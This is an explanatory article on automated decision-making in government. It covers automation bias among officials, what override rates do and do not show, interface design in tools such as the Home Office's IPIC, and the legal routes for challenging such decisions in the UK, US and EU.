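# Challenging automated government decisions: deference to machine outputs, its consequences and the means of redress

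## Automated government decisions and the ways to challenge them

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make a decision about a person, or to recommend, score or select cases for an official who decides. Governments use it to calculate benefits, pick out tax returns for inspection, sort visa applications, allocate care and direct police patrols. Some of these decisions are wrong, as were some that clerks made on paper, and correcting them relies heavily on the people affected to object. How well that works depends on contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision effectively, and on redress, the correction of a wrong decision and repair of the harm it did.

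The definition covers much that an official might not call automated. Suppose a department uses software to rank ten thousand claims by how suspicious they look, and its staff then investigate the top two hundred. The ranking determines who gets investigated, which may be most of what matters to those two hundred claimants, even though the department can truthfully say that people make all its decisions.

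### From fixed rules to language models

At the simple end, programmers turn a statute into fixed rules: a claimant with these earnings and this rent receives this much. The program gives the same answer to the same inputs every time, and a patient person with a copy of the rules could redo the sum by hand. (The answer can still be wrong, because the programmers misread the statute or somebody typed in the wrong rent.)

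Data matching compares records that two bodies appear to hold about the same person, such as the earnings on a benefit claim and the earnings in tax records, and flags any difference. An official still has to find out which record is wrong, or whether both belong to the same person.

Risk scores are further removed from the individual's own facts. Many come from machine learning. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that a machine-learning system identifies patterns in existing data and applies them to new cases, so its reliability depends on the data, the design and the testing. Lord Paddick named two British examples in a House of Lords debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Rules* (2022): a Durham tool for predicting how likely someone was to commit a crime, and a Home Office tool for detecting sham marriages. Such scores are hard to contest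 because, while a claimant can prove what she earned in March, it's much less clear how she could prove that she doesn't resemble people who committed fraud in the past.

Language models, which generate text, are the newest type of system in use. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 US agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. Many of these uses are office work that does not affect anyone's entitlement. But a model that summarises a medical file for an assessor could omit the one sentence that would decide a claim, and the claimant would then have no rule or score to challenge.

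The sophistication of the software is a poor guide to how much an official does, since a very simple program can issue a penalty with no official involved, while a very elaborate one may only advise. The legal scholar Oliver Butler, whom Huq cites, calls decision-making in which software only advises "augmented". UK law distinguishes augmented decisions from automated ones, and its strongest statutory safeguards apply when no human takes a meaningful part.

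### How much of it there is

Governments mostly count automated systems and rarely count the decisions those systems produce. The most useful British figure comes from the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public register in which public bodies describe the tools they use and why. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 records in May 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI* reported 125 in April 2026. Central departments and their arm's-length bodies must publish records, but police forces and local councils are not covered by the requirement. It applies to tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public", as a minister put it in a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). A chatbot that gives out opening hours can therefore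 count the same as a tool that helps assess eligibility for a benefit.

The US federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact" (GovExec, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). Only 1,818 of the total had been deployed or piloted (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026). The inventory omits the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

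The smaller American number is closer to a count of ADM, but it depends on a contestable test. Agencies apply the high-impact label where AI is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, called this "extremely narrow as a definition" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler objected that it can be very hard to tell whether a system is the principal basis for a decision, but easy to tell whether it forms part of the process. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found 32 uses that had carried a risk label in 2024 and lost it in 2025, nine of them in law enforcement at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI did not form the principal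 basis of a decision, which means an advisory system can drop out of the count because an official signs off on the result.

### The routes of challenge

This section describes the ways to challenge a decision in the UK and, where the courts are involved, in England in particular. Other countries have similar routes under other names.

The first way to challenge a decision is internal review, in which the public body that made the decision reconsiders it. For most UK benefits, a claimant must request this before going further. In principle it is the most flexible route, because the reviewer can re-examine the facts, the law and any matter of judgment, and substitute a better decision. However, the reviewer cannot change the regulations or switch off the software, and often works from the same records as the original decision-maker.

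In a tribunal appeal, a judge independent of the department decides the dispute, sometimes with expert members. In a benefits case, the tribunal can hear the claimant, weigh new evidence and replace the decision with the right one. This is the most powerful remedy for a single wrong decision, but a right of appeal exists only where legislation grants one. A benefit claimant cannot appeal against a decision to suspend payments during an investigation, and no tribunal hears appeals against being selected for investigation, a selection that many risk scores make. A successful appeal also settles only that case. If the same fault has produced thousands of other wrong decisions, those stand until the people affected appeal or the department corrects them on its own initiative.

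In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its decision was the best one. The claimant needs the court's permission, must bring the claim quickly, and will usually have to use up any right of appeal first. If she wins, the court normally cancels the decision and sends it back to the public body, which may lawfully reach the same result again.

The case that Huq takes as a starting point shows how narrow the court's examination can be. In *Tameside*, decided in the 1970s, a minister had ordered a council to go ahead and abolish its grammar schools. He knew that teachers were threatening not to help select pupils, but had not established whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without them. Lord Diplock held that the minister had not adequately informed himself. The case gave rise to a duty on officials to make reasonable inquiries,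 which later courts have read cautiously. Even if further inquiry would have been sensible, a judge will intervene only where no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough to decide.

Huq argues that when an official relies heavily on an AI recommendation, reasonable inquiry should include whether the system is suitable and reliable. That seems a correct reading of the principle, but it is still an argument about how courts should apply an old case. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook, doubts that the existing standard is demanding enough and suggests closer scrutiny where AI puts fundamental rights at risk. Even on Huq's account, showing that nobody checked the software is not enough for a claimant to win. She must also show that the missing information was so central that deciding without it was irrational. She may have another argument if the official has in effect handed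 over a discretion that the law gave to the official personally. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* suggests that automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output and overlook evidence that it is wrong, may make such a handover more likely.

Judicial review can challenge the system itself, which an individual appeal generally can't. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for Ed Bridges, a councillor who had challenged South Wales Police over live facial recognition, and found the force's use of it unlawful on several grounds. But the Home Office minister Lord Sharpe, in the same 2022 debate reported in Parallel Parliament, called the case a compliance failure and said that the court had confirmed a legal basis for the technology. New national guidance followed, and facial recognition stayed in use.

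An ombudsman investigates maladministration, such as long delays, misleading advice or a department ignoring its own procedures. This route is suited to complaints about the harm that accompanies a wrong decision, such as months without money or unanswered letters. The ombudsman can only recommend an apology, compensation or a change of practice and, unlike a tribunal, cannot reverse a refusal of benefit.

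The last route is a data-protection complaint, made first to the public body and then, if necessary, to the data-protection regulator. It can get a person a copy of the data held about her and have inaccurate entries corrected. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the main data-protection law, has also given people the right to receive information about significant decisions based solely on automated processing, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Huq points out that these rights do not extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influenced the result. The regulator also enforces only data-protection law, so it doesn't decide who is entitled to housing support.

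An individual normally has to start each of these routes. In *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) argues that the state and its suppliers, rather than members of the public, should bear the whole onus of recognising and challenging unlawful systems. They would do so through audits, impact assessments and compulsory incident reports. British ministers had rejected much of this approach four years earlier.

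### The Lords committee and the "culture of deference"

In March 2022 the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee published *Technology rules?*, a report on AI and similar tools in policing and criminal justice in England and Wales. The committee's announcement, carried by Wired-Gov as *Technology used in the justice system is outpacing scrutiny and regulation*, said its proposals would reverse a situation in which "a culture of deference towards new technologies" minimised the benefits and maximised the risks. Although the committee was writing about the justice system, the phrase also applies well to benefits and visas, where it can describe an institution's settled habit of treating a system's output as right unless someone proves otherwise.

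*Police use of advanced technologies must not undermine human rights* (UK Parliament, 2022) describes a parliamentary committee's finding that users tended to think "the computer must be right" and had no compulsory training that might teach them otherwise. The committee also found no register of the algorithms in use, so people subject to them could hardly find out that they were. Most public bodies lacked the expertise to evaluate what they bought, and vendors often made untested claims. More than 30 bodies and programmes had a role in governance, yet the committee could not work out who was ultimately responsible. Its chair, Baroness Hamwee, compared the situation to Horizon, the Post Office accounting system whose errors had ruined branch managers.

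It recommended a compulsory register, a national body to certify tools before the police could use them, mandatory training, legislation setting minimum standards, and a duty of candour requiring the police to be open about the technology they used. The government rejected almost all of this in June 2022, saying that "a comprehensive network of checks and balances" already existed, as Computer Weekly's *Government rejects Lords police tech inquiry recommendations* reported. It said certification could be prohibitively costly and create false confidence. The concern about false confidence has some merit, because an officer who trusts a tool too much might well trust a certified one more. It is a weaker objection to a register, which would not involve certifying tools.

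Ministers were also inconsistent about the courts. In January 2022 the policing minister, Kit Malthouse, told the committee that the courts should test police use of these technologies, in preference to new legislation. In the debate that November, Lord Sharpe said that court challenges were resource-intensive and best kept for exceptional circumstances, and directed people with concerns to the police inspectorate, the police complaints body, the equality commission and the data-protection regulator. Hamwee had already answered both positions by saying that nothing goes to court unless someone takes it there, and that doing so needs "determination, emotional energy and money".

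### Where deference acts

The committee was thinking mainly of the people who operate the tools. The person who receives the decision can have the same habit, as can the reviewer, tribunal or court that hears the challenge. These groups need separate remedies. Better training for officials doesn't help a claimant who never appeals, and a clearer decision letter won't help her if the judge presumes that the database is correct.

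Denise Harker, an invented claimant, works part time in a school kitchen and receives a means-tested benefit. Her previous employer accidentally reported her final month's pay to the tax authority twice. Data matching finds £1,240 that she never declared, a scoring tool rates her claim high-risk, and the system recommends suspending her payments and recovering the money.

Officials are the first to defer to the machine's output. The caseworker sees the match, the score and an "approve" button. One call to the employer would clear the matter up, but the caseworker approves without making it because the tax record looks authoritative and the queue is long. If that approval counts as meaningful human involvement, Denise may also lose her Article 22C rights.

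Then the letter arrives, and the affected person defers to it. The letter says official records show undeclared earnings. Denise is fairly sure she was paid once, but that was eight months ago, and she supposes the tax office must know. If she agrees to repay in instalments, the error becomes permanent. The system may also appear more accurate, because the department now has a flagged claim and the claimant has accepted the debt.

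Suppose she asks for an internal review instead. The reviewer opens the same file, finds the same two entries and confirms the decision, so two officials have now relied on the same faulty record. This is deference by reviewers, and it can also happen at the tribunal, where she brings bank statements that show a single payment. If the judge asks for evidence of a second payment, the appeal will probably be allowed quickly. But a judge who presumes that the tax record is correct will want her to prove that the second payment was never made, and may wonder whether she has another account.

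Courts have long faced this difficulty. In the 2022 debate in Parallel Parliament, Lord Hope, a retired senior judge, described an appeal by a man whose conviction rested on an early form of facial recognition. Problems with legal aid had left him without an expert to challenge it. The appeal judges set the conviction aside so that he could have a retrial with expert help, and the second jury convicted him again. Proper testing may show that the machine's evidence was right, which is itself a reason to test it.

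If Denise wins, the tribunal restores her entitlement, but it has no power over the matching software, which will go on treating duplicate wage reports as undeclared income. She could seek judicial review of the practice of suspending payments on a match alone, but a court may decide that she no longer has a live dispute because her own money has been restored. An ombudsman could recommend redress for the overdraft charges and the months of worry. The data-protection complaint might be worth making first, because the next data match can flag her again until somebody corrects the duplicate entry.

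## Why officials accept what the system recommends

The caseworker who suspended Denise Harker's benefit never called her old employer. That may have been automation bias, which includes both overlooking evidence against a system's output and failing to look for it. Psychologists have documented it mainly in aviation and healthcare, where people have long worked with automated aids. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, take two causes from that research: people believe the system is better at the task than they are, and they are reluctant to do demanding mental work when they already have an answer.

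A better tool can make this worse. According to *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, the problem seems to grow as automation improves, and it affects experts as much as novices, often despite rigorous training. It isn't hard to see why. An official whose software is wrong every tenth time will catch a mistake before lunch and keep checking. If it is wrong once in a thousand cases, she may check conscientiously for weeks, find nothing, and reasonably conclude that checking wastes her time. By the time the bad case arrives, she has stopped looking. (This also limits what the Lords committee's mandatory training could achieve, although training could still teach officers where a particular tool tends to fail.)

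It is less certain that all this applies to government offices. The same guide drew on 35 systematic reviews of AI in government, which contained surprisingly little about automation bias. Unlike a pilot, an official handling a benefit claim usually has more than a few seconds to decide, but she may never learn that she got it wrong.

### Three experiments in the Netherlands

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested the question directly, using a scenario based on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithmic score despite a good record. Participants played board members of a Dutch high school who could keep only two of three teachers on trial contracts. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The researchers told randomly chosen participants that a machine-learning algorithm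 had produced the scores, and told the rest that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

The scores always conflicted with the written evaluations. One teacher had a score of 4 and the others had 6 and 8, but one of the higher-scoring teachers always had the worst written evaluation. In some versions, the teacher with the 4 had the best evaluation of the three. A participant who dismissed her was therefore following the score despite the written evidence. Comparing the algorithm with consultants matters because some people will defer to any expert who gives them a number, and only a difference between the groups would suggest that people defer to machines in particular.

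The first two experiments used members of the Dutch public, which is fairly realistic because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers. The third used civil servants. In the second and third, the researchers also varied whether the low-scoring teacher had a typical Dutch surname or the Moroccan surname El Amrani.

| Share who dismissed the low-scoring teacher | February 2020: 605 citizens | March 2020: 904 citizens | February 2021: 1,345 civil servants |
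|---|---|---|---|
| Score from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Score from consultants | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Teacher with a Dutch name | not varied | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Teacher with a Moroccan name | not varied | 12.3% | 5.0% |

(The last two rows leave out participants who were not of Dutch descent.)

Most people overrode the score, whether it came from an algorithm or from consultants. In the first two experiments, the differences between the two sources were small enough to be chance. Among the civil servants, the difference was statistically significant and in the opposite direction, with officials trusting the algorithm less than the consultants.

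The names served to test for selective adherence, which is following advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it when it doesn't. Its harm falls on people who fit the stereotype, whereas an official with automation bias would accept a wrong fraud flag against anybody. An official prone to selective adherence might investigate carefully when the flag falls on someone she finds respectable, but accept it without checking when it falls on someone she already half suspected. Her overall override rate could look normal despite this bias.

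In the second experiment, participants were more likely to act on the low score when it belonged to the teacher with the Moroccan name. The evidence is fairly weak. The result was statistically significant on the one-sided test the researchers had planned (p = 0.042), but not on a two-sided test (p = 0.083) or when they excluded participants who had not read the task properly. If the effect is real, the algorithm's score did not create, worsen or remove the prejudice. The raw gap between the two names was larger with consultants' scores (6.2% against 12.9%) than with the algorithm's (10.6% against 11.6%), although that difference could also be chance.

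Evidence from American courts is similar. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override low risk scores for black defendants than for white defendants. In experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, laypeople relied more on an algorithm when it predicted high risk for a black defendant or low risk for a white one.

The civil servants showed the opposite pattern and were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. This is probably largely because the Dutch government had resigned weeks earlier over the childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials relied on an algorithm that used nationality to flag families for scrutiny. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap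 between the algorithm (6.9%) and the consultants (8.8%) was smaller and not statistically significant. The researchers read the result as a sincere reaction to the scandal, but concede that officials answering a government-linked panel may also have wanted to look unprejudiced.

These experiments count against the idea that officials accept whatever a computer tells them, but they are much weaker evidence about an ordinary working day. Every participant had the contradicting evidence on the same screen as the score, whereas Denise's caseworker would have had to find it. Participants had no queue of cases, and dismissing one teacher took no more effort than dismissing another. They also used the tool only once, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow as officials gain experience of systems that usually perform well. The design measures whether people follow a score, but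 not whether they should. If the score really was 95% accurate, some participants who confidently overrode it may have dismissed the wrong teacher.

### Override rates in the field

The override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that officials change, is very different in Spain from the Dutch results. Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a man who has abused his partner will attack her again. The interior ministry launched it in July 2007, according to the legal journal Questione Giustizia. A police officer enters answers about the case, and the resulting risk level guides how much protection the woman gets. At the higher levels, this can include patrols past her home, a place in a shelter and police monitoring of the abuser.

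Officers are trained in when to overrule the score, but the New York Times found that they accepted it about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same figure. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, had repeatedly offered the ministry a free internal audit since 2018, without result, so it carried out an external one with a foundation that supports abused women. Only 35% of the women it covered knew their risk score.

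In 2022, Lobna Hemid told police in Madrid that her husband of more than ten years regularly punched and kicked her (The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her*, 2024). An officer clicked through 35 yes-or-no questions, and VioGén rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating, and she went home. Her husband later killed her. An officer who had treated the rating as one opinion among several might have arranged protection, though we can't infer from one case how often that would happen.

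Catalonia has a comparable tool for prisoners, RisCanvi, which estimates risks such as reoffending. *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) examines it alongside VioGén as a problem of automation bias and constitutional guarantees. Officials have different chances to disagree with the two tools, because prison staff may have known a man for months before they see his score, while a police officer may have met the woman whose risk is being assessed only an hour earlier.

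Poland's job centres show that officials can accept a system's recommendations without trusting it. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, the centres used software to sort unemployed people between 2014 and 2019. Staff interviewed each person, and the software scored each answer from 0 to 8 and used the total to assign one of three profiles. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that 2% of unemployed people were placed in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that people in the third profile lost access to most job programmes and could not appeal against their profile.

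AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. But HIIG notes that the rules made it difficult to move a person to another category. A clerk who applied a profile she thought was nonsense was following the rules, not showing automation bias. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* reports that officials elsewhere in government also sometimes use an algorithm despite misgivings, or don't use one they trust.

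Even a reliable count of changed profiles would have missed some resistance in Poland, because clerks conducted the interview. A sympathetic clerk could have steered a person towards answers that produced a better profile, without overriding the system.

### What a low override rate proves

An official who accepts 95% of a system's recommendations may not be deferring too much, because a good system needs few corrections. If the system is right in 97 cases out of 100, an official who overrides 20 of those 100 recommendations is wrong at least 17 times. To judge the official, one has to know which recommendations she changed.

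In a hypothetical benefits department, software makes 1,000 recommendations to pay or refuse benefits, and 50 of them, or 5%, are wrong. Two offices each handle an identical set of these cases, and each overrides 50 recommendations, an override rate of 5%. Overriding a correct recommendation results in a wrong decision.

| | Nobody overrides | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations changed | 0 | 50 | 50 |
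| Wrong recommendations put right | 0 | 40 | 5 |
| Right recommendations made wrong | 0 | 10 | 45 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 50 | 20 | 90 |

The north office cuts the errors from 50 to 20. The south office leaves 45 of the original errors in place and adds 45 of its own, so its claimants would have done better with no human review. Both offices override the system at the same rate, so an inspector who looked only at that rate could not tell them apart. Results like the south office's are one reason the scholar Ben Green criticises laws that rely on human oversight as a safeguard.

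Two other figures show the difference between the offices. The north office corrected 80% of the wrong recommendations and replaced about 1% of the right ones with wrong decisions. For the south office, the figures were 10% and nearly 5%. To calculate them, somebody has to establish the right answers independently, for example by having experienced staff rework a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendations. That is expensive, which may be why the override rate tends to be cited instead.

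Officials cannot correct more errors than the number of recommendations they override. Had the software been wrong in 200 of the 1,000 cases, 50 overrides would have left at least 150 wrong decisions. A low override rate therefore suggests that officials are leaving many errors uncorrected if there is separate evidence that the tool is often wrong.

For VioGén that evidence is hard to get. If the police protect a woman whom the system rates at high risk and nothing happens to her, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. Officers may also agree with a rating without deferring to it. The Star reports that about 85% of the more than 100,000 women with active cases in November 2024 were classified as being at little risk, and an officer working without software might well have reached the same view in most of those cases. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology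 and Justice, the current form has 39 indicators and four levels from low to extreme, and officers may adjust the result upward. An officer who thinks a score too high would then leave it unchanged and be counted as agreeing with it.

According to a passage of the Eticas audit in the AI Incident Database, officers raised the risk level in only 5% of cases, and did so less often when they felt overworked. Since the tool is no more accurate when officers are overworked, they are presumably accepting some scores on busy days that they would have corrected on quiet ones. This is evidence of deference in a way that the 95% acceptance rate alone is not, though Eticas warns that its sample was not representative, so the size of the effect is unknown. All of these acceptance figures predate Spain's overhaul of the system in January 2025.

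### Time, information and blame

An intelligent, conscientious official who knows that the software makes mistakes can still accept nearly everything it recommends, because checking takes so long. Suppose that Denise's caseworker has 40 flagged claims to clear in a seven-hour day, which gives her ten and a half minutes for each. Calling an employer takes 15 minutes, and one flag in 20 is wrong. If she called about every claim, she would spend five hours on the telephone for each error she found. Her manager would notice the five hours because the office has a target for cleared claims, but the error she caught would probably not appear in any statistic.

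She could do far better if she knew which claims to check. A one-line warning that the matching software sometimes counts a final month's pay twice would have made Denise's file stand out, because it shows two identical payments from a job that had just ended. Officials often lack such information, as the untrained police users in the Lords committee's inquiry did. Such warnings seem to help. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* describes early evidence from simulated trials that warning judges about the relatively low accuracy of criminal risk tools can counteract some automation bias.

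Fear of blame gives an official who cares about her job another reason to accept the output, even when she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If the caseworker approves the suspension and it turns out to be wrong, she can point to the tax record, the score and the procedure. If she releases the money and Denise turns out to be a fraudster, the file will record the system's warning and name the caseworker as the official who ignored it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a related idea from automation research, the "moral buffer", in which people feel less responsible for a decision when they think the machine is in charge.

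The guide reports that holding decision-makers accountable seems to reduce over-reliance, because people are less likely to take an output at face value when they have something at stake. But if an office investigates only the cases in which an official departed from the recommendation, more accountability gives officials more reason to follow it. To reduce over-reliance, the office would also have to hold them accountable for careless acceptances.

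### How a screen can favour acceptance

Software can build this imbalance into its interface. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. According to a decision notice from the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, the Home Office wants staff to spend more time on casework and less on "searching for the next suitable action or record to consider". That is a sensible aim for a department with a large backlog.

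Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes what the campaign group learned about the tool after a year of freedom-of-information requests. Training materials mention recommendations about deportation, immigration bail conditions and the settlement scheme for EU citizens. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change their decision after rejecting a recommendation than after accepting one.

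An official who receives 60 recommendations in a day and doubts ten of them would spend 50 minutes typing explanations if she rejected all ten and each explanation took five minutes. Accepting them would take no extra time, so she will probably reject the two or three worst and accept the rest. If she has second thoughts the following week, she may find that she can still reverse a rejection but not an acceptance, because the period for changing an acceptance is shorter.

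Requiring officials to give reasons when they reject a recommendation is defensible. The reasons help developers see where the tool is failing, and having to write them may restrain an official who would otherwise override recommendations out of prejudice. But when officials don't have to explain an acceptance, the migrant, her lawyer and any later reviewer may have no record of whether anybody considered the case. One organisation with clients in the immigration system says, in a statement published by Privacy International, that officials sometimes accept IPIC recommendations without giving any reasons, and that the tool plays a part in decisions about people in detention.

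This account rests largely on a critic's reading of documents that the Home Office released only in part. The department has refused to list the decisions for which IPIC makes recommendations, arguing that migrants would use the information to game the system. The released documents show that the design favours acceptance, but they do not include an override rate, so they do not show how strongly officials respond to it. Privacy International complained to the data-protection regulator on 18 August 2025 (*Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). Chiusi's (2026) survey of Home Office systems in *Automated Discrimination* still lists IPIC among the tools in use or on trial.

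Designers can also discourage deference through "cognitive forcing", which means building a system that requires its users to stay alert, for instance by making officials record their own view before they see the recommendation. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* presents this as an alternative to simply adding explanations to the output, but notes a likely trade-off, since users may like a system less the more attention it requires. A department with a backlog would probably also object to the extra time.

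Chiusi also lists AI that summarises asylum interviews and information about applicants' home countries. These language models raise a different difficulty because a summary contains no recommendation. The official has nothing to reject, and the office cannot calculate an override rate. If the summary of an interview leaves out a decisive sentence, the official could discover the omission only by reading the transcript, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

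### Officials who resist

Some people instead trust algorithms too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make mistakes, and often avoided the algorithm even when it had performed better. A government official might ignore a system's useful warning because last month's was wrong.

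Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory before trial in 2011, partly to detain fewer people, but judges seem to have followed the tool less over time. Stevenson's study, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc summarise it, found that releases rose at first and that the increase almost disappeared within a few years. This does not fit well with the prediction that officials defer more as they get used to a system. Familiarity may well increase reliance on a tool that mostly confirms what officials would have done anyway, and reduce it when the tool often recommends something risky, such as releasing a defendant.

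The most hopeful evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners at a child-abuse hotline use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. This gave researchers a rare chance to study real cases in which they knew the score was wrong and the call screeners did not. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, reports that call screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

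Unlike Denise's caseworker, the screeners had heard what the caller said, so they could compare the score with an account of the family that did not come from the same software. The errors were also easier to notice, because a fault that scrambles a few scores can produce a number that looks odd given the facts of the case. If a model instead overstated the risk for every family that had ever used public mental-health services, the screeners would have seen high scores for such families since their first day, and no single score would look out of place.

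## What people are told about the decision

The hotline screeners in Allegheny County could compare a score with what a caller had told them, but someone who receives an automated decision usually has only a letter. In its letter to Denise Harker, the department did not mention the matching software or the risk score, or give the employer's name or the date of the supposedly undeclared payment, so nobody could have spotted a duplicate wage report from the letter.

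To challenge the decision, Denise needs to know that the department used an automated system, what data the system held about her, how those data led to the result, and how she can contest it. If the letter gives only an address and a deadline, she can object, but she can say little except that she is honest.

In her case the data would probably be enough. If the letter listed two payments of £1,240 from the same employer on the same day, she would see the mistake at once, without needing to know how the scoring worked. But a system can also produce an absurd result from accurate data. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes an Arkansas system that reduced an amputee's home care because he had no "foot problems". The entry was true in a sense, so to contest the cut he had to find out how the system used it.

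Knowing that an agency used software also changes what a person looks for. Denise will probably write about her character and work history if she believes an official studied her file. If she knows that a program compared two databases, she or an adviser can ask for both entries. For years the US government would not tell travellers whether they were on its No-Fly List. Calo and Citron report that the matching software misidentified thousands of people with similar names, including toddlers.

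### Secrecy, technical illiteracy and complexity

*How the Machine 'Thinks'* (Jenna Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its results. First, a company or government may keep the workings secret to protect its trade secrets, prevent cheating or avoid scrutiny. Second, most people cannot read code. Third, some machine learning is so complex that even an expert with all the code and data may not understand it. Burrell's example was a network that recognises handwritten digits without breaking the task into the steps a person might describe, such as looking for loops and straight lines.

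Disclosure ends secrecy, but it helps people without technical knowledge only if somebody can interpret what the government discloses, such as a programmer working with a legal-aid lawyer. Denise would gain nothing from receiving 40,000 lines of code in the post, but one specialist who read them could help everyone whose wages the software had counted twice.

Disclosure helps least when a model is too complex to understand. Publishing a large model's internal numbers does not explain why it scored one claim at 78 and another at 41. Experts can still learn something by testing the model, for example by changing one fact in a claim to see whether the score changes. A department can also choose a model simple enough to explain, but it has to do so before buying one.

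Officials can know as little as claimants about why a decision was made. The older American benefits systems that Calo and Citron discuss often kept no record of the steps behind each decision, known as an audit trail. Without that record, an agency may want to explain a refusal but have nothing to disclose.

### Home care and teachers' scores in the United States

Arkansas introduced a home-care algorithm in 2016 to save money. The algorithm replaced nurses' assessments of how much help disabled people needed, and according to Calo and Citron, some severely disabled people then spent hours alone without access to food, a toilet or medicine. The people affected could not learn why their hours of care had been cut. The agency's officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked, and the algorithm's designers and the software vendors could not or would not explain it. Under cross-examination,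 the agency and its partners conceded that they had missed the errors the claimants' side had found, and that they often lacked the expertise to find them.

Recipients sued in federal and state court. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, a federal judge found in 2016 that the department's letters did not explain the cuts well enough to satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. That ruling called for better letters, which a department can write even when a cut is unjustified. In *Ledgerwood*, in state court, recipients argued that the department had adopted the algorithm without properly notifying the public and inviting comment. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the system in 2017, a trial judge struck down the underlying rule in 2018, and the state later moved to a different method. Recipients therefore got the algorithm removed by challenging how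 the state had adopted it, rather than what the state had told individuals.

Idaho's health department used a budget tool to set how much support disabled people received on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The tool cut many people's support drastically, and Calo and Citron write that it did so "without meaningful explanation". The department at first treated the formula as a trade secret, so recipients could see that their budget was smaller but not how it had been calculated. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal court held in 2016 that the arrangement violated due process. Once the claimants' experts could examine the tool, they found faults well beyond the poor notices, and the court required the state to correct both the tool and the notices. In a 2017 settlement, the state agreed to develop a replacement tool.

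The Houston school district rated teachers partly on a score meant to measure how much each had improved pupils' test results. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its software secret. Teachers could see their scores, but neither they nor the district could recalculate them. The district also told teachers that correcting one person's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for all of them, which might change everyone else's score.

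A federal judge ruled in 2017 that the teachers' due-process claim could go to trial, although he dismissed their other constitutional claims. He did not order SAS to publish anything, reasoning that when a public body makes high-stakes employment decisions with a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to end the policy and leave the trade secret alone. The district settled that autumn and agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as teachers had no way to verify them. Ending the policy is a neat answer to a supplier's claim of confidentiality, because the company keeps its secret but the government has one less reason to buy the product. It does less for people who have already lost a job or a year of care.

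### The right to an explanation in Europe

American claimants had to rely on a general guarantee of fair procedure. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but for years it was unclear what an organisation had to disclose. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) clarified much of this on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

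An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not explaining the logic behind the assessment. A second court, which had to enforce that judgment, asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

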